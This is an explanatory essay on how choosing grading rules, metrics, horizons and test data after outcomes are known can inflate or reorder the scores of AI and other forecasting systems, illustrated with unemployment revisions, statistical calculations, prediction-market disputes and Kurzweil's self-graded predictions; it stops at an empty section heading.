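# Choosing grading rules before outcomes when evaluating AI forecasting systems

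## What a grading rule consists of

An AI forecasting system is a computer program that estimates the probability of a future event or the value of a future quantity. Nearly all recent ones use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which is trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. An evaluator scores a forecasting system by comparing its forecasts with what happened. The grading rule is everything that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, from the definition of the event to the formula.

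A late choice is any part of the grading rule that the evaluator decides after learning some or all of the outcomes. It can make the same forecasts look skilled or unskilled, even when the evaluator is honest and reports every fact correctly.

### What the systems do

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers any system in which a language model contributes to a scored prediction about something not yet observed. The prediction can be a probability, a category, a single number or a probability distribution over possible values. Commentary that cannot be scored is excluded. The simplest systems are a single model answering one prompt, but most serious systems do much more.

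*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a large forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Given a yes-or-no question, the system starts several copies of a language model. Each copy searches the news independently, choosing each new search based on what it has already found, and produces a probability. A supervising model then reads the reasoning of all the copies, looks for disagreements, runs further searches to settle them and produces a single probability. Finally, a statistical correction moves this number away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. They may put 60% on an event that deserves 85%. The system needs several copies because single runs are unstable. A run can miss a key article, start from a wrong idea of how often such events happen, or produce an odd result by chance.

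Other systems have simpler designs. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that 86% of the winners in a fall 2025 bot tournament combined several forecasts per question. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which tests how a fake news article changes forecasts, includes one system that reports the median of eight runs and another that reports the mean of eight runs without a supervisor or correction.

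Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from July 2026, describes a test in which an AI forecasting system was asked whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. After five minutes and $8 of computing, the system answered 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, someone whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate, gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. Elsewhere in the post, a forecaster would have to ask, for example, whether the total number of colds should halve or the number of people who catch one in a given year. The first system's answer also included the caveat that the US does not routinely count colds, so it may be impossible to establish the outcome.

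By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best humans, or nearly so, which is close enough that a small change in the grading rule can reorder them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports likely parity on the institute's own public test, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in that comparison are old. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professional forecasters beat the bots on Metaculus by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models some months behind the specialised systems and considers AI forecasting still largely unproven on "what happens if" questions.

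### One forecast, several grades

Suppose that in June 2025, just after the May figure comes out, a system forecasts a 70% chance that the US unemployment rate will rise. This forecast is hard to grade, even though most readers would feel they understood it, because "rise" leaves open how long to wait, which version of the statistics to use and how big the change has to be.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) has the figures needed to test the possibilities. Once a year, the agency recalculates its seasonal adjustment (the correction for regular swings such as holiday hiring) and revises the official unemployment rate for past months. The 2025 revision changed the rate by 0.1 percentage points in four of the ten months that had one.

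| Wait | Figures | What counts as a rise | Rate in May, then at the end | Did it rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | First release | Any increase | 4.2%, 4.1% | No |
| One month | Revised | Any increase | 4.3%, 4.1% | No |
| Three months | First release | At least 0.1 points | 4.2%, 4.3% | Yes |
| Three months | Revised, as published | Any increase | 4.3%, 4.3% | No |
| Three months | Revised, unrounded | Any increase | 4.25%, 4.32% | Yes |
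| Three months | Revised, unrounded | At least 0.1 points | 4.25%, 4.32% | No |

The unrounded rates can be calculated from the agency's revised head counts. In May, 7.248 million people were unemployed out of a labour force of 170.492 million, and in August, 7.380 million out of 170.750 million. The rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points, but both months round to 4.3%. So the system was right in August on the first figures, wrong on the revised rounded figures, and right on the revised unrounded figures unless the rise had to be at least 0.1 points.

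All of these readings are defensible. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open has used different versions of the same statistic in its questions. *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025) uses the figure "when first released". *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025), which concerns a rate of 4.8% or higher, also counts the first revision but not later ones. Either rule is good, provided that forecasters know which one applies.

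An evaluator could also argue for a higher threshold. The official rate comes from a survey of households, so it varies a little by chance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, a one-month change in September 2025 had to reach 0.21 points for the agency to rule out sampling error with 90% confidence. To count only rises that are more than noise, the evaluator might therefore require 0.2 points, and every row of the table would then be a "no".

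### The parts of the rule

A forecasting question, in the formal scheme of Xu and colleagues, has to specify a target, a horizon or a rule for resolving the event, and the form of the answer. That is enough for someone to make a forecast. Grading it takes more, and a complete grading rule has six parts:

- The resolution criteria are the written conditions, and the source, that settle the answer to a question. For unemployment they name the agency, the release and the number of decimals.
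- The horizon is the time between the forecast and the moment at which the evaluator reads the outcome: one month or three, in the example.
- A threshold is a cut-off that turns a quantity or a probability into a yes or a no. "At least 0.1 points" is a threshold, and so is the 50% line above which an evaluator treats a probability as a "yes".
- The metric is the formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a number.
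- The reference forecast is what the evaluator compares the system's score with, such as a simple rule, a market price or a human forecast.
- Exclusions are the questions or forecasts that the evaluator leaves out, together with whatever takes their place.

Rules for excluding questions can affect a system's score. The US government shut down on October 1, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics never collected the household data needed to calculate that month's unemployment rate. A forecast made in September that the rate would rise by October therefore has no outcome. One evaluator could drop the question. Another could use the next available month, November, when the first published rate was 4.6%, up from 4.4% in September, and count the forecast as correct. Both policies are defensible, but anyone who chooses between them in December already knows which one favors the system.

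### Accuracy and the Brier score

Accuracy and directional accuracy are common metrics. Accuracy is the share of forecasts that were correct. A probability is not correct or incorrect by itself, so a threshold is needed to convert it to "yes" or "no". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual convention, in which 50% or more counts as "yes" and anything lower as "no". Directional accuracy is the share of up-or-down forecasts that got the direction of a change right.

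The Brier score grades the stated probability without rounding it to a yes or no. G. W. Brier proposed it in 1950 in the *Monthly Weather Review*, and *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the Forecasting Research Institute's public test. The score for one question is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average of these. Lower scores are better. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

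For the single unemployment forecast, the squared error is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the rate rose and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. A second system gave the rise only a 40% chance. The first-release figures for August show a rise, so the 70% forecast has the lower error, 0.09 against 0.36. The revised figures as published show no rise, so the 70% forecast has the higher error, 0.49 against 0.16, and which system scores better depends on the release chosen.

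The metric can do something similar with the outcomes held fixed. Say the system makes ten such forecasts, each of 70%, and the rate rises in six of the ten cases. Accuracy comes out like this:

6 correct calls out of 10 forecasts  
6 ÷ 10 = 60%

And the Brier score like this:

(6 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) ÷ 10  
= (0.54 + 1.96) ÷ 10 = 0.25

If a system gives each event in a set a 70% chance and 60% of them happen, its accuracy is 60%, which sounds better than a coin flip. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as it would have earned by answering 50% every time. Both numbers are correct. The system leaned the right way more often than not, but it was overconfident. Accuracy does not measure that overconfidence, because forecasts of 51% or 99% would also have been 60% accurate.

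The 60% doesn't establish much skill at picking directions either. The base rate, meaning how often the event happens in the set of questions, was also 60%, so a person who said "up" every time would have been right as often as the system. Somebody who knew the base rate and answered 60% throughout would have scored 0.24, narrowly beating the system. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme case: a perfect hit rate on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is no evidence of ability. The reference forecast belongs in the rule because a percentage of correct answers is so little evidence of skill without one.

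Paleka and colleagues would keep accuracy as a sanity check but never make it the main metric for yes-or-no questions, because it gives forecasters no incentive to report honest probabilities. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means it does give forecasters that incentive.

Published scores are often transformed versions of standard ones, too. ForecastBench reports an index on which higher is better. Perfect foresight scores 100 on it and a permanent 50-50 forecast scores 50 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). These correspond to Brier scores of 0 and 0.25.

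### Backtests and live evaluations

In a live evaluation, the system records its forecasts before the outcomes exist, and the evaluator waits for the outcomes to grade them. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard but say it is impractical for rapid work, because a round can last months or years. Researchers therefore usually run a backtest. They pick a past date, try to restrict the system to information available then, ask it about events between that date and the present, and grade the answers immediately.

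The drawback is that the evaluator in a backtest already has the outcomes, and so can choose any part of the grading rule after seeing them. In the unemployment example, someone testing the system in 2026 would have both the first and revised figures. They could try one month and then three, switch from first releases to revised data, or replace "any increase" with a tenth of a point. They could report accuracy because the Brier score was unimpressive, or compare the system with a coin flip because a human crowd was too hard to beat. They could also exclude anything that involves October, or pick the starting months knowing how each one turned out.

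Few people would do this cynically. More likely, an evaluator rechecks a question after a bad score but not after a good one. The recheck may well find a real flaw, such as the rounding in the August figure, and correcting it feels like diligence. But an evaluator who rechecks only the bad scores leaves any flaws behind the good scores uncorrected.

Leakage is a different fault, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data or searches and improves the forecast. A backtest without leakage can still use a grading rule that someone chose after the outcomes were known.

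Borrowing questions from an existing benchmark leaves an evaluator fewer choices, since other people wrote the resolution criteria. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 400 question-date pairs from ForecastBench and reports the highest overall score among the external systems it compares. It lists as a limitation that a backtest does not establish live performance. Whoever runs a backtest on borrowed questions usually still chooses the dates, the rival systems and the primary metric.

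Live evaluation guarantees that the forecasts came before the outcomes, but not that the grading rule did. For example, an evaluator could collect live forecasts of unemployment but wait until both the first and revised figures were out before choosing which to grade against. Karger and colleagues provide an example of a written rule. Their questions from public datasets follow fixed templates that include the threshold, such as an increase of at least 10% in the number of protests in Niger. They ask each question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years, and resolve it with the latest available data, so a revised figure replaces the first one. They grade forecasts with the Brier score and compare systems with superforecasters and members of the public. If a system skips a dataset question, they assign it a forecast of 50%.

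## How much choosing the rule afterwards can raise a score

The gain from choosing a rule afterwards depends mostly on how often the evaluator does it. Picking a single rule for a whole test usually adds a few percentage points. Picking a separate rule for each forecast can add tens of points, and using a bigger test doesn't reduce that gain. Both gains are easiest to calculate for a forecaster with no skill, because everything above 50% then comes from luck and selection.

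### One rule for the whole test

Suppose a system answers 200 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Its accuracy is 50% on average, but any particular test will come out somewhat higher or lower. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

About two tests in three will therefore give the coin-tosser between 46.5% and 53.5%.

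Now suppose that the evaluator has three possible horizons, two releases of the data and two thresholds. That makes 12 grading rules. The evaluator grades the same 200 forecasts under all 12 and reports the best result. If no rule favors the system on average, and the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the reported score will average

50% + e × σ × √(1 − ρ).

Here σ is the standard deviation, 3.5 points. K is the number of rules, and e is the average of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of e is 0.56 for two rules, 1.16 for five and 1.63 for 12. ρ is the correlation between the scores under any two rules, which is 0 if the scores are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

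| Rules tried | Average best score, independent rules | Average best score, correlation 0.8 | Chance that at least one independent rule passes a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 50.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 51.8% | 23% |
| 12 | 55.8% | 52.6% | 46% |

The last column concerns the usual test of statistical significance, which a forecaster without skill passes one time in 20. With 12 independent rules, the chance of passing under at least one is 46% (1 − 0.95^12). On 200 questions, passing takes an accuracy of about 55.8%, which is roughly the average best-of-12 score. If scores under the different rules have a correlation of 0.8, the chance of at least one pass falls to about 16%, still about three times the 5% rate for a single rule.

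The factor √(1 − ρ) appears because an evaluator choosing between rules can only benefit from luck that differs between them. If a lucky run of coin tosses raises the score under every rule, the evaluator gets that luck whichever rule they choose. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014) proved the result in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence* for normally distributed estimates with the same true value and the same pairwise correlation. They applied it to gene-expression data, where researchers pick out the largest of thousands of estimated effects, but the same mathematics applies to choosing between rules.

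For a coin-tosser, a correlation of 0.8 between two rules means that they give the same outcome on 90% of the questions. Independent rules would agree on only half of the questions, as if they concerned different events. Variants of one question, such as first-release and revised unemployment figures, will usually agree much more often than that, so the column for correlated rules is more realistic.

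The gain shrinks as the test grows. The best of 12 independent rules averages 61.5% with 50 questions and 51.8% with 2,000. But the number of questions can be misleading when their outcomes are related. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. A system that committed to one winner would tend to get those questions right or wrong together. A correlation of just 0.02 between the correctness of any two answers raises the standard deviation for 200 questions from 3.5 points to 7.9, and the gain from choosing among rules grows in proportion.

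These gains don't depend much on the bell curve. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper on rankings of language models, includes a proof that the best of several independent scores from the same distribution is higher on average than a single score, whatever the distribution, as long as the scores vary. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved that the average gain from K independent scores with the same standard deviation σ can't exceed σ × √((K − 1) ÷ 2). With 12 rules and 200 questions, that limit is 8.3 points, compared with an average gain of 5.8 under the bell curve.

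Viakhirev and colleagues also measured the effect with a language model, but they varied the model's settings instead of the grading rule and used exam questions rather than forecasts. They ran one small model in eight configurations, which differed in prompt, amount of randomness, and whether the model reasoned step by step. When all eight answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the winner's score averaged 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.9 points. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of questions, which would multiply the noise by about 2.8. Much of the rest comes from sharing the questions, because an easy shared set raises every configuration's score.

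Their results also show where the formula overstates the problem. It assumes that every rule would give the same score in the long run, as it would for a coin-tosser. If one option is really better than the others, it will often win for that reason, and luck will inflate the winning score less. On the 64 shared questions, the largest of the eight errors averaged 5.2 points, but the winner's excess was only 3.1. Similarly, if a system has real skill at one-month forecasts and none at one-year forecasts, a score for the one-month horizon may reflect a real ability even if the horizon was chosen afterwards, though a narrower ability than the reader supposes.

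A hostile evaluator can use the same freedom. Reporting the worst of 12 independent rules would give the coin-tosser an average of 44.2%.

### A separate rule for each forecast

If two rules agree on 180 of the 200 questions, a coin-tosser gets about 90 of those 180 right. On each of the other 20, the answer is correct under one rule and incorrect under the other, so an evaluator who chooses the rule separately for each question can count all 20 as correct. The score is then about 110 out of 200, or 55%. Choosing the better of the two rules for the whole test would have given 50.9%.

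With 2,000 questions, the system scores only 50.3% on average if the evaluator picks one rule for the whole test, but still scores 55% if the evaluator decides question by question. Adding questions averages out luck, but it also adds disputed cases, and an evaluator who decides question by question settles every one in the system's favor.

Excluding questions afterwards can also raise a score. If the coin-tosser gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong, and the evaluator finds reasons to drop 20 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 50% to 100 out of 180, or 55.6%. Each reason may be sound, but the evaluator has looked for reasons only among the wrong answers.

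The gain is much larger when the rules often disagree, as they do for forecasts of direction with no stated horizon. Suppose a system predicts that a share price will rise or fall, and the evaluator counts the prediction as correct if the price has moved that way after one, five or 20 trading days. If the price follows a random walk without drift, each day's change is independent of the past and as likely to be up as down, so no forecaster has a better than 50% chance of being right at any single horizon.

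To find the accuracy under the looser rule, it is easier to calculate the chance of being wrong all three times. If the three horizons were independent, that chance would be 1 in 8. They are not, because the change over five days includes the change over the first day, and the change over 20 days includes both. The correlation between the changes over a shorter and a longer period is the square root of the ratio of their lengths:

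- 1 and 5 days: √(1 ÷ 5) = 0.447
- 1 and 20 days: √(1 ÷ 20) = 0.224
- 5 and 20 days: √(5 ÷ 20) = 0.5

Weisstein, in *Trivariate Normal Distribution*, gives the formula for the chance that three correlated normal variables with mean zero are all negative. An "up" call is wrong at every horizon when all three changes are negative, and by symmetry the chance is the same for a "down" call:

1/8 + (arcsin 0.447 + arcsin 0.224 + arcsin 0.5) ÷ 4π  
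= 0.125 + (0.464 + 0.226 + 0.524) ÷ 12.566  
= 0.125 + 0.097 = 0.222

The call is wrong at all three horizons 22% of the time, so it is right on at least one 78% of the time. Choosing the horizon afterwards therefore adds 28 points of accuracy without any skill. The resulting 78% is close to the 80% in one published claim about predicting the direction of stocks.

Choosing between just two horizons can raise the score a lot. The corresponding formula for two variables, known as Sheppard's theorem and included in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010), gives a 68% chance that a call is correct at one day or at five. An evaluator could go further and accept a call if the price closes on the right side of its starting point on any of the next 20 days. By a classical result on random walks, the chance that this never happens is 12.5%, so the accuracy would be 87.5%.

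If the evaluator instead looks at the same three horizons but has to pick one for the entire test, the best of the three averages about 52.6% on 200 unrelated calls. The only difference is that the evaluator chooses once rather than 200 times.

If a strict evaluator instead required a call to be right at all three horizons, the coin-tosser would score 22%. A rule of "right at any of three horizons" can be legitimate if the evaluator fixes it beforehand, unlike choosing a favorable horizon for each call. The score to beat is then 78%, not 50%.

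### When the choice reverses a ranking

The calculations so far cover gains that come from luck. Two grading rules can also disagree because they measure different abilities, and then the gain from choosing between them afterwards has to be measured from data. The best measurements come from time-series forecasting, in which a program predicts the next values in a series of numbers such as monthly sales. None of the studies in the rest of this section tested a language model on forecasting questions like those about unemployment.

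In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) forecast the monthly value of work completed through their employer, Field Nation, which runs a marketplace for technical repair work. They used 24 methods and a simple reference method. The methods ranged from textbook formulas to large models pretrained on many numerical series. The one the company uses takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

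Islam and Mohammed graded forecasts at two levels, using the same data and period. For the whole market, the company's method came second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better.

The ranking for individual customers also included more methods and used different forecast dates and a different error measure. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the comparison using the same 19 methods and eight forecast dates for both rankings. The company's method was again second on the market total, and it was 17th on individual customers. Ranking the market total by the error measure used for customers moved the method from second to first, so the error measure doesn't explain the reversal either. They also weighted each customer by its volume of business, to check whether small customers were responsible,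 but the method rose only from 23rd to 20th on the longer list.

This happens because individual customers' ups and downs largely cancel out in the total. In a typical month the market total moved by 7% of its average level, while the figure for the median customer was 32%. Almost any method can follow a smooth seasonal curve, but methods differ more on erratic customers. Even dividing the customers into just five groups by size changed the ranking. When Islam and Mohammed forecast each group's total, the company's method dropped from second to 14th of 19 on one of their ranking measures.

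Luck plays almost no part in this result. When the sample of customers was redrawn 2,000 times, the company's method ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the draws. A larger test would confirm both rankings, because the method is good at one task and poor at the other. An evaluator who chose between the tasks after seeing the scores could present the method as nearly the best or nearly the worst, with strong evidence for either claim.

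Changing the forecast horizon, by contrast, hardly changed the ranking. Islam and Mohammed reran the customer comparison with forecasts of twelve months instead of six, leaving out one method that needed too much computing. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and no method moved more than three places. Late choices are therefore not all equally serious, and a robustness check that varied only the horizon would have given false reassurance that the ranking was solid.

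Changing the metric sometimes changed how methods ranked. Methods that gave the best single-number forecasts did not reliably give the best ranges. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers who buy only occasionally. But on public sales data from Walmart stores, Islam and Mohammed found that the two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.89, and they could not explain the difference. Metrics for probability forecasts can also disagree. The Brier score at one threshold can rank two systems in the opposite order from the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold.

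The reversal between totals and individual series did appear in the Walmart data. A method of the same kind as the company's ranked first of seven methods on total sales but last on sales of individual products in individual stores. It also fell from first to last on Australian tourism figures, where even the individual series are smooth, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better. These replications matter because outsiders cannot check the original result, which is based on the company's private data.

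Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, asked how often changing the evaluation procedure changes which model wins. They forecast daily levels of PM10, a form of particulate air pollution, one to seven days ahead at 425 monitoring stations in Europe and 365 in the US. They compared a model that repeats the last value, a standard statistical model and a machine-learning model based on decision trees. They trained each model once on older data under one procedure and retrained it every month under the other. Both procedures are common, and they graded forecasts of the same days under each.

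The procedures picked different winners, on at least four of the seven horizons, at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. To see whether any small change would do as much, Monahan and da Silva also made minor adjustments within each procedure:

| Change at the European stations | Stations with a different winner, three models | Stations with a different winner, nine models |
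|---|---|---|
| Switch between the two procedures | 35.3% | 60.2% |
| Move the monthly retraining date by 15 days | 4.9% | 22.8% |
| Move the end of the training data by one or three months | 0.8% | 27.2% |

With nine models, near-ties for first place are more common, and even a minor adjustment changed the winner at about a quarter of the stations. Rankings also changed more at stations where a statistical test could not confidently distinguish between the procedures' forecasts or between the models.

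Their first check of the effect of moving the retraining date failed because it also changed which days they graded. On a scale from 0 (identical rankings) to 2 (completely reversed rankings), the rankings shifted by 0.72, nearly as much as the 0.80 from switching procedures. When they graded the same days each time, the shift fell to 0.23, so most of the apparent effect had come from changing the test questions.

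The PM10 study measures more than the effect of the grading rule, because retraining a model also changes its forecasts. The 35.3% figure may also be too high. Monahan and da Silva refined some of their criteria during the study, then fixed the whole specification and ran it once on stations they had set aside. Among these, the winner changed at 20.3% of the 271 background stations and 23.1% of the 520 stations near traffic or industry, though the margins of error overlap with the original estimate.

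### Picking the test data

Choosing which datasets to report gives an evaluator far more options than choosing between two procedures. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets, and there are 715 ways to choose four from 13.

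| Datasets reported | Methods that could come first | Methods that could reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 (54%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| 4 | 6 of 13 (46%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

A favorable choice of six datasets could still put 77% of the methods in the top three. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Selective choice of datasets helped methods with uneven results the most. Informer, a neural network for long time series, ranked anywhere from first to 13th depending on the dataset, and a favorable choice of up to five datasets could make it the winner.

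These figures show what a selective researcher could do, not how many published results were produced that way. Roque and colleagues also count an unrepresentative selection as cherry-picking even if it was random. A researcher who picks four datasets for convenience before running anything may still get a misleading winner, but cannot steer the result toward a favorite.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), written by the maintainers of a large collection of datasets, shows that choosing datasets after scoring can make a method with little merit look good. The task was sorting time series into categories rather than forecasting. The maintainers' "new method" deleted the first quarter of every series and then applied the standard technique. They reported results on 20 datasets, and the method beat the standard technique on all of them, but it was no improvement on the full archive. They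 add that a reader who sees only the 20 results has essentially no way to tell whether researchers chose the datasets before or after computing the scores.

Fixing the data in advance removes that doubt but doesn't guarantee a good test. *Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) criticizes nine datasets that became the standard for long-range forecasting. Most of them, such as electricity use and road traffic, follow strong daily or weekly cycles that simple methods capture well. Complex neural networks can therefore improve on each other without beating a simple linear model. The paper extends the criticism to language models adapted for numerical series, citing experiments in which the forecasts were as good or better with the language model removed. Everyone who used the nine datasets followed a rule they had not invented, so the problem was a poor choice of data, not a choice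 made after seeing the results.

### Language-model forecasters

A search of preprints found no study that measures how much choosing grading rules after the outcomes were known has inflated scores across language-model forecasting benchmarks. Paleka and colleagues address the closest subject, criticizing the metrics and question selection in several well-known tests, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower the claimed performance. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) is about leakage, not the late choice of grading rules.

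The coin-toss calculations also apply to language models, because the results depend only on the forecasts, the outcomes and the evaluator's freedom to choose. The reversals in sales and pollution forecasting are weaker evidence about language models. They show that reasonable choices can reorder competing methods, but a set of political questions has no obvious equivalent of a market total. The share of winners that would change could also be higher or lower than 35%.

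Anyone who has stored a system's forecasts could measure the inflation directly and fairly easily by grading them under every rule a reasonable evaluator might have used and seeing where the published score falls in the range. A score near the top would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove that the rule was chosen after the outcomes were known, because an evaluator can also pick a favorable rule in advance by chance.

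Readers can't tell from the stored forecasts how many rules the evaluator tried. Finance has had a similar problem for longer. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complained that analysts rarely report how many versions of a trading strategy they tested, so investors can't judge how much of an impressive backtest is luck. Statistical corrections for trying many rules require the number tried, or at least a believable estimate of it.

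## Settling in advance what counts as the outcome

If a question is vague, the evaluator can grade each forecast by a different rule. Resolution criteria should be specific enough that a stranger who reads them after the event reaches the same answer as the person who wrote them, which takes more words than most people expect.

### Rewriting a vague question

In the question "Will the British economy speed up?", "economy" could mean output, wages or jobs, and "speed up" could mean compared with last quarter or last year. A better question is whether gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, will grow faster in April–June 2026 than it did in January–March, with growth measured from the previous quarter.

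That still leaves open which release counts, because statisticians revise GDP for years. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked whether the first estimate of GDP growth for the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The answer comes from the Office for National Statistics release of August 13. Writing the 0.6% into the question keeps the threshold fixed even if the August release revises the first quarter too. Because the question says "exceed", another 0.6% counts as a "no".

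A deadline needs a time zone, since December 31 ends in Auckland 21 hours before it ends in Los Angeles. A question also needs a rule for what happens if no answer appears. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. An expert who checked 100 of them concluded that three should have been annulled, meaning withdrawn without an answer. A US government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one. For the other two, the permitted sources did not publish the required figure, and the question writer could have checked this beforehand.

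Web pages are awkward sources because they change. One question in the same set asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any awards from a road-safety program on its website between October 15 and December 31, 2025. One model sometimes found archived copies from that period. Another checked only the current page, saw a "last updated" date inside the window, and answered. Saving a copy of the page at the deadline would avoid the problem.

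With all of this written down, the question about the British economy becomes:

> Will UK GDP growth for April–June 2026, compared with the previous quarter, exceed 0.6%? The answer comes from the Office for National Statistics' first estimate, to one decimal place. If the office corrects that figure within 24 hours, the corrected figure counts; later revisions do not. If no estimate appears by 23:59 UTC on September 30, 2026, the evaluator annuls the question for every system. A person who has not seen the forecasts resolves the question. Anyone may object within seven days, and a second person, named in advance, makes the final decision.

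The 24 hours and the seven days are arbitrary. Other values would work just as well, as long as the evaluator picks them before August 13.

### Disputes

Disputes on Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events, show how often criteria fail when money depends on them. When a market ends, someone proposes an outcome, which becomes final unless another person challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of the UMA digital token vote on the outcome. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%.

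Each extra school grade of reading difficulty in a market's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute as those that used an automatic data feed. These associations may not be causal, since people may write longer rules when they expect disputes.

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) are more doubtful that wording matters. They showed language models the rules of equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, and the best model told them apart with only 57% accuracy. They concluded that disputes come mostly from later events, such as conflicting reports. The two findings are compatible. Clear rules may make disputes less likely, but Mahrous and Di Pietro could not predict individual disputes either, so every question needs a procedure for settling one.

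One market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30, 2025, drew over $200 million in trading. As Wen and colleagues recount, he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, and others objected that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. People proposed and challenged both answers, and the token vote ended in "no". Angry traders called the decision subjective, and UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated it. A definition of "suit" in the rules might have prevented the argument.

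Sometimes a question's wording is clear but the possible answers don't cover what happened. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship whose format allowed only one winner, but Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners.

### What vagueness was worth to Ray Kurzweil

The clearest example of different graders scoring vague predictions comes from a human forecaster rather than an AI system. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 of them and graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and three as wrong.

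Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they were willing to, on a five-point scale from true to false, giving 531 ratings in total. Armstrong told them to allow Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but not to give him the benefit of the doubt. They had to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, rated all but one of the statements under nearly the same instructions.

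| Graders | True, at least broadly | False, at least broadly | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% | 13% |

Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards. He graded this as correct by counting MP3 players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and graded this as correct partly because people carried devices in their pockets.

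Vague wording explains only part of the 44-point gap between Kurzweil and the first group. He had an interest in the result, the volunteers may have got some facts wrong, and the two sides divided the text differently. Kurzweil's own count also changed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which he counted 108 predictions from the same book and rated 102 entirely or essentially correct. The 12-point gap between the volunteer groups may better show how much the wording left open, since neither group was grading its own predictions.

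Kurzweil has also made a prediction with rules agreed in advance. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to be mistaken for a human in conversation. The two negotiated detailed rules for the test. Kurzweil writes that if a computer passes in 2033, his vision will still have been "essentially correct", but he accepts that Kapor would win the bet.

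### Questions that give their own answers away

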